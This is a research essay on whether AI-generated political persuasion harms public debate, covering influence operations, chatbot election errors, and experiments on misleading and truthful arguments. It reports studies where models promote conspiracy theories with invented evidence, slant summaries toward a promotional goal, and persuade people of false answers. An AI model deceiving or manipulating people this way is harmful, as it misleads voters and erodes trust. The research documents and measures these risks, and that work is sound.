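Everyone in these studies had signed up for paid research. A voter at home can close the chat, and most people don't want to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about tax policy. Hackenburg and colleagues mention early evidence that the long, information-filled conversations in which AI persuades best may be the hardest to create in real life.

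The documented influence operations mostly reached few people. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far such operations spread. Category One means that the campaign stayed on one platform and showed no sign of reaching people beyond its own accounts. Most of its posts got little or no response, and the data-centre campaign did no better.

OpenAI can describe only the operations that used its products and that it caught. It notes that Chinese operations of this kind favour Chinese models run on the operators' own computers, where OpenAI can't monitor them. The record therefore leaves out an unknown number of campaigns, perhaps including the more careful ones. OpenAI also has a stake in the subject, since one of the networks was attacking its reputation.

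In October 2026, a month before the American midterm elections, OpenAI described further operations. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operatives had used the chatbot to write updates for their bosses, which helped connect Russia to campaigns nobody had attributed to it. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cites people familiar with American intelligence who considered Russia the most aggressive of the three countries online around the midterms. American officials worried that foreign governments would use AI to plan large propaganda campaigns against the vote, but in mid-October it was unclear whether they were doing so.

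On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and more than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account. Independent researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

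The number of views doesn't measure how many viewers believed the video, or how many could vote in Texas. But the case shows that products people use every day can repeat a false claim from a fake account in their answers. Readers may trust such an answer more than a stranger's post.

Estimates of how many voters get political information from language models depend on the question asked. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. About half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8% said they were using them for information about the elections. A survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, which Xinhua also reported, found that about two in five had already received election details from an AI summary in a search engine. People who never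 ask a chatbot about politics may still read an AI summary at the top of their search results.

Most people who ask chatbots about politics want simple facts. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, describe an analysis by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler of conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and far more of these asked for facts, such as the date of an election, than for a judgement about whom to support. Answering such factual questions is very different from the sustained argument that changed opinions in the experiments.

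The evidence therefore only partly supports the third premise. Machine-written political text reaches large numbers of people, but there is little evidence that persuasive conversations like those in the experiments are common in ordinary life.

### Deliberate misuse and honest mistakes

Reports about the midterms often discussed propaganda and chatbots' ordinary mistakes together. The two problems need different remedies, and the mistakes are weaker evidence that generated claims harm public debate, because nobody is using them to promote one side.

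*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) summarised a *Washington Post* test of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. One guide for a Missouri voter included a Senate seat that was not up for election. The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an address nearly 48% of the time, a figure the article's subheading presented as an error rate. When they did name a district, they got it wrong 22% of the time, so roughly one request in nine produced a wrong district.

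Other tests gave better results. Kevin Greene of Princeton University asked chatbots when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. According to Bode and Groome, most answers were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, though accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice tested six chatbots and found them promisingly good at rejecting election conspiracy theories.

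A wrong date or district is a serious error because it can make someone lose their vote. But such errors don't support any position, so there's no reason to expect them to shift opinion in one direction. The Spanish results are a partial exception, because mistakes that fall more heavily on one group of voters could favour a party even if nobody intended it.

The Talarico case combined both problems, because chatbots accidentally repeated a lie that people had deliberately told in a video. Wilkins reports that the false information in the voter guides usually came from other AI-generated websites, so a propagandist may only need to put text where a chatbot will find it. Drozdiak reports that people who track foreign propaganda have the same worry.

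### Whether opposing voices cancel the effect

The fourth premise is that if both sides in a political contest use AI, their efforts will not fully offset each other. They might largely do so, however, because opponents have always answered misleading political campaigns.

One reason is timing. When the Talarico video appeared, chatbots had no authoritative rebuttal to find. Researchers call this a data void, a subject on which so little reliable information exists that anyone can fill the gap. Almost 24 hours later, the chatbots were still repeating the claim, and AI Overview was citing pages that did not mention it. Texans were already voting by then, so a correction would come too late for anyone who had cast a ballot.

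Federal, state and industry bodies that might quickly correct a false claim were also cooperating less closely before the midterms, according to *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Opponents may also have unequal resources. The elite debaters made a handful of factual claims per conversation, while the unrestricted AI made about 37. Nobody could check and answer all of those as fast as the AI produces them. In a private chat, an opponent never sees the claims. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that wealthy campaigns and governments may get the best systems first. They add that even with equal access, the companies that build the models would still hold power because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

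Two opposing campaigns of the same size would not necessarily cancel out, because one may persuade more people than the other. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 26% of opponents to support the liberal policy, but only 12% of supporters away from it. The two groups were different people, so the difference might reflect the participants or the choice of issues rather than the model.

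The case against the premise is fairly strong, though. Chatbots will argue for either side, and in that same experiment only one conversation included a refusal. Cheap persuasion could help a small charity or a local campaign compete with a rich opponent that already employs professional writers. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility, and also point out that generated claims should be compared with existing political advocacy, much of which is already selective or misleading.

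The experiments probably also overstate the effect because each participant heard a practised advocate for one side and no reply from the other. On a contested topic, most voters will soon hear the other side from friends, the news or another AI. A long conversation about an obscure local proposal may resemble the experiments more than one about immigration.

Even if the two sides did balance, some harm would remain. Suppose one person moves 10 points to the left because of a false claim, and another moves 10 points to the right because of a different false claim. Average opinion is unchanged, but both people are now misinformed.

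### How much could average opinion move?

A rough calculation helps to put the experimental results in proportion. Suppose that AI conversations move opinion by 10 points, that they reach 1% of voters, and that 40% of the effect lasts until it matters. The change in average opinion is

10 × 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.04 points

on a scale of 100. No ordinary opinion poll could detect that.

The sceptics' main argument is that even if AI is very persuasive in experiments, they expect it to change public opinion little because so few people have these conversations with it. Hackenburg and colleagues say of their own findings that online content varies much more in audience size than in persuasiveness, so for mass persuasion it can matter more how many people see something than how convincing it is. People's limited attention and settled views have long made it hard to change opinions lastingly, and AI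 doesn't obviously remove either obstacle. Platforms may also make it harder for automated accounts to reach people by verifying users' identities.

The estimate could still be too low. A campaign that reaches 1% of a country's voters might concentrate on one marginal district and reach 20% of voters there. The change in that district would be 0.8 points. A campaign on the eve of an election would also have a larger effect, because the effect would have less time to fade. Without any fading, the national figure is 0.1 points.

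Repeated exposure would also increase it. Suppose the same people have one such conversation every month, each effect shrinks to 40% of its previous size every month, and the effects add up. Just before each new conversation, the accumulated effect would approach 10 × 0.4/(1 − 0.4), or about 6.7 points per person, instead of 4. The average across all voters would be 0.067 points. Nobody knows whether the effects add up like this, and people may well tire of the arguments.

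Small changes matter more in a close election. In a race with a million voters, AI conversations might reach 10,000 of them. If a tenth of those people switched from one candidate to the other and 40% of the switches lasted, 400 votes would change sides. The gap between the candidates would change by 800, because each switch subtracts a vote from one and adds it to the other. Some elections are closer than that. However, a 10-point change in agreement with a policy doesn't mean that one person in ten changes their vote, and it may not change any votes.

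Other assumptions make the result too high. If only 14% of the effect remains, as in the follow-up after five to ten months, the change is 0.014 points. It would be even smaller if people at home paid less attention than people in paid studies, or if the other side replied.

Average opinion is also the wrong measure for some kinds of harm. If the 10,000 people in the imaginary race all talked to the most persuasive AI from the 2025 experiments, they would encounter more than 60,000 inaccurate claims in total. Even if a poll might show no change in opinion, someone who skipped a flu vaccination because of one of those claims could fall ill.

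## False, misleading and merely one-sided claims

Inaccurate claims are only part of what misleads people. Much of the Chinese propaganda about data centres would have passed a filter that removed only false statements. But removing everything one-sided would delete nearly all political argument, including honest arguments. It therefore helps to separate opinions, false factual claims, true claims chosen to mislead, and arguments that are fair but one-sided.

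### Four claims about a minimum wage

Suppose a city raised its minimum wage a year ago. Since then, 20,000 low-paid workers have earned more. Restaurants employ 300 more people, mainly because a new stadium brings them customers, while shops employ 800 fewer. Other employment in the city has not changed. The council is considering another increase, and a campaigner who supports it asks a language model for some short claims.

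The model writes, "Anyone who works full time deserves a wage they can live on." This is an opinion, so employment figures can't prove it false.

It also writes, "The city has more jobs than it did before the increase." This claim is false, because the city has 500 fewer jobs.

Another of its claims is "Restaurants employ 300 more people than they did before the increase." The statement is true, but many readers will conclude that the city gained jobs. Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering.

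The model's last claim is "The increase raised the pay of 20,000 low-paid workers, and another would help them again." This argument is fair but one-sided, because it gives a true and relevant reason and leaves opponents to bring up the lost jobs.

The claims about restaurants and pay both leave out the shops. A reader who learns about the shops and the stadium should stop treating the restaurant figure as a sign that the increase was good for jobs, but should still count the higher pay in favour of the policy, even if they decide that the lost jobs matter more.

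These distinctions blur easily. The opinion about full-time workers suggests that the present wage is too low to live on, which could be checked against evidence. The IBM annotators had the same trouble separating facts from opinions. A small change of wording can also turn paltering into falsehood. "The increase created 300 restaurant jobs" is false if the restaurants hired because of the stadium. If nobody knew why they had hired, the claim would be unsupported rather than false.

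Whether a selective claim misleads also depends on the setting. In a formal debate, the audience expects each speaker to be selective, and an opponent will probably mention the shops. If a voter asks a chatbot whether the increase led to job losses and gets only the restaurant figure, the same sentence is seriously misleading. Even the fair argument about pay would mislead someone who took it for a full assessment of the policy.

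Paltering normally implies that someone means to mislead, so the term is hard to apply when a machine wrote the text. The campaigner may have asked for something deceptive, or the model may just have produced a likely sentence about restaurants. The reader gets the same false impression either way, so defining misleading text by its effect on readers is often more practical.

### How messages mislead

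In *RCMN*, Yi (2026) defines a message as misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages differs from the one the evidence supports, whether or not its individual statements are true. One of Yi's examples is a post with accurate figures for American poverty under Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Readers would probably conclude that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's increased it. But the post gave too little attention to the pandemic, temporary relief payments and the choice of poverty measure, all of which affect what the figures mean.

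Yi collected 2,216 messages from 2019 to 2025 that fact-checkers had examined. A language model proposed labels for each message, and people checked the labels against the evidence. Of these messages, 2,052 have a label for their main way of misleading. The examples in the table apply Yi's six categories to the imaginary city.

| How the message misleads | Share of messages | What a campaigner might do |
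|---|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | 24.8% | Conclude from the restaurant figure that higher wages create jobs |
| Exaggeration or distorted numbers | 22.8% | Turn 300 extra restaurant jobs into "thousands" |
| Omission or selective presentation | 17.6% | Give the restaurant figure without the shops |
| Fabrication or alteration | 16.1% | Invent a favourable study |
| Wrong context | 11.2% | Use a real photograph of a job fair in another city |
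| Misattribution | 7.5% | Credit the campaign's own figures to the national statistics office |

About one message in six is an outright fabrication. Other messages can also be false, for example if they exaggerate a number or misattribute a quotation, so they are not all paltering. Omission, unsupported inference and wrong context are the categories closest to paltering. Together they make up a little over half of the messages, though some of those messages also contain false statements. The shares cover only messages that fact-checkers thought worth investigating, so they are weak evidence about political talk in general.

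Yi also labelled each message's apparent intent. Of the misleading messages, 73% had "distortive" intent, compared with none of the 63 that were not misleading. This difference is partly a matter of definition, because Yi's definition of distortive intent includes steering readers towards a conclusion that the evidence does not support. Three-quarters of the messages that were not misleading still had persuasive intent, which may be the more useful finding. Emotional language is not a reliable sign of a misleading message either. Although it was more common in misleading messages, the association was weak.

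Yi gave five language models only a claim and a short description of its context, and asked what a reader would conclude. Between 84% and 97% of their answers fully matched the reference answers. The models were much worse at identifying how a message misled, which often depends on facts missing from the text.

### Distortion with all the facts included

A writer can mislead with true statements without leaving any facts out. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests whether language models distort a fixed set of facts when they have something to promote. It uses 160 invented scenarios, such as a family choosing a health insurance plan. Each comes with six facts that the model must treat as true, three for the decision and three against it.

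Each model wrote two summaries of the same facts, one under neutral instructions and one while playing a role with a goal, such as an enrolment specialist whose employer wants more families to join the plan. No model was told to deceive anyone.

Giannouris and colleagues compared the two summaries on five measures: which facts the model included, how many words it gave each side, which side came first, whether it kept the numbers, and how it worded the facts. The score for inclusion, for example, is

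(share of favourable facts included) − (share of unfavourable facts included).

The distortion is this score for the promotional summary minus the same score for the neutral one. A positive result means the goal tilted the summary towards favourable facts.

On average, the 12 model configurations in the test included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts when they had a goal and 99.6% when they did not. Having a goal changed the order and wording of facts much more. The favourable fact came first in roughly 11 more out of every 100 pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact. A judging model scored the wording of each fact as 1 if it helped the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it hurt the goal. The average score rose by 0.20, equivalent to one fact in five moving from neutral to favourable wording.

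In the insurance scenario, the most a family might have to pay in a year was $8,900. The neutral summary gave the figure and described the limit as high. The promotional one called it "just $8,900". It also presented the plan's refusal to cover most care outside its network as an "emergency safety net". (The model added an unsupported claim that this restriction kept premiums low, so this summary did not stick entirely to the facts.)

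An account of the imaginary city in this style would mention both the restaurants and the shops, but it would put the restaurants first and might call the 800 lost jobs "a modest adjustment in retail". Software that looks only for omissions would not flag it.

A summary can be persuasive without being misleading, so the researchers asked two annotators about each quality separately. The annotators saw all six facts and did not know which summary was promotional. They found that the promotional summary gave a better impression than the facts warranted in 56% of their judgements on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and in 14% on the 25 pairs with the lowest. The scores therefore track something readers notice, although many high-scoring summaries did not strike the annotators as misleading.

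The effect was largest in scenarios about the media, workplaces and finance, and close to zero for most models in legal ones. When the researchers told two small models not to soften or amplify any fact, the shift in wording fell by nearly two-thirds. A company that runs a chatbot could add such an instruction, though a campaigner who wants slanted text has no reason to.

### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

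This would matter less if true conclusions were easier to argue for than false ones, because even a small advantage might gradually make beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) looked for such an advantage in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. Each participant then had a text conversation with a language model that argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random, and rated their belief again. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the chosen theories as false and only 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a false conclusion.

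In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

The averages don't show that debunking produced large changes in belief more often than promotion did. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promotion more often led people to think the theory might be partly true, while debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon it.

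However, people liked the misleading model better. They rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information and found it less adversarial. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. This may be partly because they had chosen theories they already half believed, so the misleading model agreed with them more.

The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's usual safeguards, and 814 people. The safeguards made almost no difference. The model promoted the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, raising belief by 11.9 points, and it lowered belief by 12.9 points when debunking it.

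### Limiting a model to accurate claims

In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, while promotion raised it by only 4.6. The researchers had preregistered the other three experiments, publicly recording their analysis plans in advance, but did not preregister this one. It repeated the plan registered for the second experiment, with only the instructions changed.

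The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, GPT-4o did not really promote the theory it was supposed to, and it often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. The rest raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of the standard model's effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the fall in the overall effect largely to the conversations where the model did not comply, but on these figures weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of it. The split is rough, because the theories GPT-4o would not promote may have been the ones with the least true material to support them.

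That remaining effect is the best experimental evidence here that paltering works. The model still persuaded people of false conclusions, although software rated only 5.9% of its supporting claims as false. Even when allowed to lie, GPT-4o had mostly made accurate claims in favour of conspiracy theories, with 26.5% false for the version without safeguards and 22.8% for the standard one. In all three experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points.

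Costello and colleagues describe this as a difference between local and global truth. An argument is locally true if each claim in it is true, and globally true if its conclusion is true. A leaflet about the imaginary city could give only accurate figures about restaurants and still lead readers to conclude falsely that the city had gained jobs. Conversely, when the version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued against conspiracy theories, its conclusion was nearly always right, but about 12% of its claims were false.

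Conversations in the third experiment contained around 12 checkable claims, about as many as in the first two, but the ones promoting a theory had much less effect. This also suggests that persuasion may not depend mainly on claim density. When a false conclusion has to rest on true claims, the available claims may be less convincing.

### Newer models and what people share

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four newer models that had their normal safeguards. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to promote a theory.

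| Model | Conversations in which it complied | Supporting claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory instead of promoting it, and sometimes refused. A company can therefore build a capable model that mostly will not promote conspiracy theories, although the other three companies had not. Among the three models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims had the largest persuasive effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give no sign that making more false claims makes a model more persuasive.

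It would have been unethical to leave people believing these claims, so after each conversation promoting one, the researchers told the participant that the AI might have used false information. A second model then corrected the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

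These corrections were given under favorable conditions. People received them immediately, from a model with access to the whole conversation, just after learning that the first model might have deceived them. Someone who reads a misleading post rarely gets a similar correction.

Debunking did have a clear advantage over promotion in changing what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share who would post against it by 22.2. Promotion by Claude or Grok increased the share who would post in favour by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance, and Gemini's effect was even smaller. In conversations where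 the model followed its instructions, debunking changed posts about three times as much as promotion did.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, perhaps because spreading a false story can damage their reputation. Nobody posted anything in the study, so the result concerns only intentions to share. It may also apply less to ordinary politics, because endorsing a conspiracy theory in public can be embarrassing, while repeating a flattering figure about restaurant jobs carries little social risk.

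### What the listener already knows

Quiz questions with known answers allow a more direct comparison of true and false arguments. In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for being right. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to succeed. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

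When Claude argued for the right answer, people chose it 88.6% of the time, compared with 45.7% when it argued for a wrong one. This gap overstates the advantage of truth, because people working alone already got 70.2% of the questions right and would have agreed with a truthful persuader most of the time anyway. Truthful arguments from Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points over that baseline, and deceptive ones lowered it by 15.1. Human persuaders moved it by 7.8 points in each direction.

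Whether the experiment supports a truth advantage depends on how the effects are counted. On those figures, deception seems to work at least as well as honesty. But a truthful persuader could improve only the 29.8% of answers that would have been wrong, while a deceptive one could spoil the other 70.2%. The truthful Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong, and the deceptive Claude spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right. People who were right may also have resisted because they knew the answer, rather than because false arguments are inherently weaker.

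Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how sure people were before the conversation. In four experiments with questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, an adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

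When the language model disagreed with people, it persuaded them 81% of the time with the truth and 71% of the time with a falsehood. This comparison covers only conversations in which the adviser's record could not distort the result. Nearly all of the gap came from people who were already confident. Jones and colleagues estimated the gap at about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% sure of their answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% sure.

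Even then, the advantage came mostly from people who were confidently right and did not change their minds. People who were confidently wrong were not much harder to correct than people who were unsure. On these deliberately tricky questions, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

This helps explain the average results for conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure, the group in which Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage. In both studies, these people may have lacked the knowledge to catch a false argument.

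Conversation also seemed to matter, perhaps because having to explain an answer exposes its weaknesses. In the third experiment, some people got only a hint naming the supposed answer. Among those who did not find out afterwards whether the adviser had been right, true hints were no more persuasive than false ones (25% and 32%). In conversation, true answers persuaded 81% of the time and false ones 48%. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, and people saw several answers from the same adviser, so earlier answers may have affected how they judged later ones.

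Some false answers were hard to defend. One question was on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size daily would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When the model had to argue for day 5, it dropped that answer and gave the correct one 54% of the time. Most political claims can't be checked with arithmetic like this. Across all the experiments, the model dropped its assigned answer in 8% of conversations when that answer was false, but in only one of 1,467 when it was true.

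Arguing for the truth helped human advisers more clearly than it helped the model. In the fourth experiment, people succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The model's gap narrowly missed statistical significance, and the study could not establish that it was smaller than the human gap. People did worst when they argued for false answers they had rejected. If this was because lying made them uncomfortable, machine-written arguments may lack a weakness that sometimes exposes human liars.

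Jones and colleagues also warn that the model's advantage may come from arguing for its usual answer rather than from truth. In their experiments, the true answer was almost always the one the model would have given if nobody had told it what to argue. If models do argue better for their usual answers, one with a mistaken belief might be more persuasive when it argues for the mistake.

The models in these experiments rarely had to mislead with true statements alone, because their instructions allowed them to lie. Only 51 of the 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones. Raters agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature they looked for (Cohen's kappa of 0.36). It is therefore hard to tell a fair argument from a misleading one, even when people know the right answer.

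The two studies disagree about whether people learn to distrust a deceptive adviser. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's success in persuading people of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers did not clearly change. Jones and colleagues found such learning only when people saw the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive on the next question as one that had been right four times (89% and 90%). Liu and colleagues' participants had money at stake and answered more questions, which may have made them more alert.

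In a public dispute, people rarely get such prompt feedback, and most know little about the relevant figures. A shop worker in the imaginary city who has watched colleagues lose their jobs may well object to the claim that the city has more jobs than before. But the worker has no obvious reason to doubt the sentence about restaurants, because it is true and contradicts nothing they have seen.

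## What a claim detector detects

Readers who see only the restaurant figure have little reason to doubt it, so software that flagged it would help them. The IBM system's filter, which its makers call a claim detector, estimates only whether a text is a claim, not whether the claim is true or fair. Several other kinds of software score arguments, and any of them is easy to mistake for a fact-checker.

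### Four kinds of score

Claim detection estimates whether a given text is a claim relevant to a given topic. Gretz and colleagues distinguish it from claim retrieval, which searches a large collection of documents for relevant claims. A detector learns from texts that people have labelled as claims or non-claims, and its score estimates whether a text takes a side on the topic.

Projects define claims differently. The prompt in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* accepts a broad reason for or against a proposal but excludes reasons that rely on a statistic, an anecdote or a named source. A detector that followed it would probably reject the sentence about 300 restaurant jobs. IBM's guidelines for annotators are looser. A statement that violent video games put teenagers at risk of violence counts as support for a ban, because someone could use it to argue for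 one.

Stance classification estimates which side a claim is on, using software trained on claims that people have labelled as for or against a proposal. *Stance Classification of Context-Dependent Claims* (Bar-Haim et al., 2017) divides the job into three steps: identifying the subjects of the proposal and the claim, deciding whether each is favourable to its subject, and deciding whether the two subjects are opposed. For example, "Low wages trap families in poverty" is unfavourable to low wages. A proposal to raise the minimum wage is favourable to higher wages, which are the opposite of low wages, so the claim supports the proposal.

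Argument-quality scoring estimates how useful people would find an argument. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, collected 30,497 short arguments on 71 topics and showed each one to ten annotators. The annotators said whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument as it stood in a speech, regardless of their own opinion. An argument's score is

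(total reliability of the annotators who said yes) / (total reliability of all its annotators),

where an annotator's reliability is their average agreement with other annotators. The argument that payday loans have excessive interest rates and trap people in debt scored 1. "i think the same as you, they should ban" scored 0.09. Average agreement was only 0.12 on quality, compared with 0.83 on which side an argument took. An annotator who knew that an argument was false might decline to recommend it, but nobody asked them to check.

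Check-worthiness detection estimates whether a statement is worth fact-checking. Detectors learn from statements that fact-checkers or trained annotators have marked as worth checking. Checking whether the statement is true comes later.

IBM treats most of these as separate tools. *Project Debater APIs* (2021) lists claim detection, stance classification and quality assessment as distinct functions among the software services from Project Debater, the company's system for debating human experts.

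### How the IBM filter works

The filter uses BERT, a language model designed for analysing text. BERT processes each word using the words before and after it, while GPT-2 uses only those before it. Developers first train BERT on unlabelled text, then add one layer and train the model again on labelled examples of a specific task, as *Argument Mining using BERT and Self-Attention based Embeddings* (2023) explains.

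In a typical classifier of this kind, BERT converts a text into a list of numbers, h, and the added layer converts h into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training adjusts w, b and BERT's own parameters to reduce the penalty

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if people labelled the text as a claim and 0 if they did not. A score of 0.9 costs about 0.11 if the text is a claim and 2.30 if it isn't.

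The IBM filter was trained to distinguish the 55,024 newspaper claims that also trained the generator from non-claims, which were fragments of sentences from the same newspapers. True and false claims had the same label, so the training did not teach the filter to score them differently.

Gretz and colleagues compared this filter with a stance classifier and a quality scorer on 331 generated texts. Human annotators had found 211 of these plausible and clearly for or against the proposal. The table counts these good claims separately among the three highest-scoring and the three lowest-scoring texts on each of the 35 design topics, so each count is out of about 105.

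| Score used for ranking | Correlation with human labels | Good claims in the top three | Good claims in the bottom three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim detection | 0.41 | 81 | 40 |
| Strength of stance | 0.12 | 70 | 56 |
| Argument quality | 0.01 | 71 | 67 |

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match with the labels, and 0 would mean no relationship. Claim detection was clearly the best of the three, but it still ranked many good claims at the bottom.

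The other two scores probably failed for different reasons. The stance classifier gave almost every generated text a high score, with an average of 0.99 out of 1, so it was little help in separating good texts from bad ones. The quality scorer was trained on the same collection of arguments as one version of the generator. It gave that version's texts an average of 0.85 and the newspaper version's 0.76, even though annotators found far fewer of the first version's texts plausible. The first version had apparently learned to imitate the style of a good argument better than it had learned to make sense.

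For the final test, each version of the generator wrote 20 texts on each of 96 topics, and the filter kept the seven with the highest scores. Of the texts it kept, 79.5% from the newspaper version and 57% from the other were plausible and took a side. Without the filter, the figures on the design topics were 73.1% and 51.4%. Because the topics were different, the apparent gain of about six percentage points only roughly indicates the filter's effect.

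The filter also keeps seven texts even if most of the 20 are bad. Only four of the 20 texts on COVID-19 drugs were usable, for example, so any choice of seven would have included at least three bad ones. Gretz and colleagues suggest setting a minimum score and generating texts until enough pass, but they leave this for later work.

### Better-formed claims, not truer ones

The filter removes some of the nonsense from the output, although it let through the claim that the workweek is the best time to start a family. Cleaner output helps a propagandist as much as it helps a student preparing for a debate. It also reduces the need to check output by hand, which OpenAI's researchers thought was limiting misuse in 2020.

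False claims can easily pass the filter. The three common falsehoods that the professional debater identified, about flu vaccination, polyamory and the alternative vote, probably passed it. All three topics were in the final test, where annotators labelled only the texts that the filter had kept.

Gretz and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of the texts the filter kept with that of the texts it discarded. Filtering out nonsense might raise accuracy slightly, since some nonsense is false. The filter might also favour common errors, because it selects text that resembles newspaper claims, and people repeat common errors in newspapers.

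A claim detector can also help build a generator. In another experiment, the IBM group used a search system and the same detector to collect 4,427 likely claims from Wikipedia, without checking them by hand. They trained GPT-2 on these claims, and annotators found 124 of the 175 resulting texts (71%) plausible, close to the 75% for the version trained on the much larger newspaper collection.

Detectors of this kind are also less reliable on unfamiliar material. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025) tested BERT and three similar models on 17 collections of labelled sentences, including one that covers the minimum wage. ItScored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that belong in the category) and recall (the share of sentences in the category that the model flags). A perfect F1 is 1. When models were tested on the collection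 they had trained on, their best scores, averaged over arguments and non-arguments, had a mean of 0.79. When they were trained on one collection and tested on another, 62% of the scores were below 0.65.

Feger and colleagues then removed punctuation and words such as "because" and "against", which made up about half of each sentence. Three of the four models did about as well on unfamiliar collections as before. They had apparently been relying largely on topic words and little on how people construct an argument. The IBM filter was not in this study, but it is built on the same kind of model and may have the same weakness.

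### Four sentences about the minimum wage

The four sentences about the imaginary city show that these scores are a poor measure of honesty. The table uses IBM's looser definition of a claim and gives the results we would expect if each detector followed its labelling rules perfectly.

| Sentence | Claim? | Stance on another increase | Argument quality | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time workers deserve a wage they can live on (opinion) | Yes | For | Probably high | No |
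| The city has more jobs than before (false) | Yes | For | Uncertain | Yes |
| Restaurants employ 300 more people (true but misleading) | Yes | For | Uncertain | Yes |
| The increase raised the pay of 20,000 workers, and another would help them again (fair but one-sided) | Yes | For | Probably high | Yes |

Claim detection and stance classification give the same result for all four sentences. The quality scores might differ, but only because the sentences about jobs don't say why the council should raise the wage again. A campaigner could add "so another increase would be good for the city", which would make the false sentence a more complete argument but no more accurate.

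Check-worthiness detection separates the opinion from the three sentences with factual content, but it does not tell the fair sentence from the false or misleading one, because that requires looking up the figures.

### What happens if the filter blocks claims

A platform that wanted to stop machine-written propaganda might use a claim detector to block texts with high scores. This would block all four sentences, along with much ordinary political argument. One collection that Feger and colleagues used contains 29,093 sentences from American presidential debates between 1960 and 2016. People had labelled 13,905 of them as containing a claim, so even a perfect detector would block 48%.

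It would also miss false statements that don't take a side, such as the wrong congressional districts that chatbots gave to voters.

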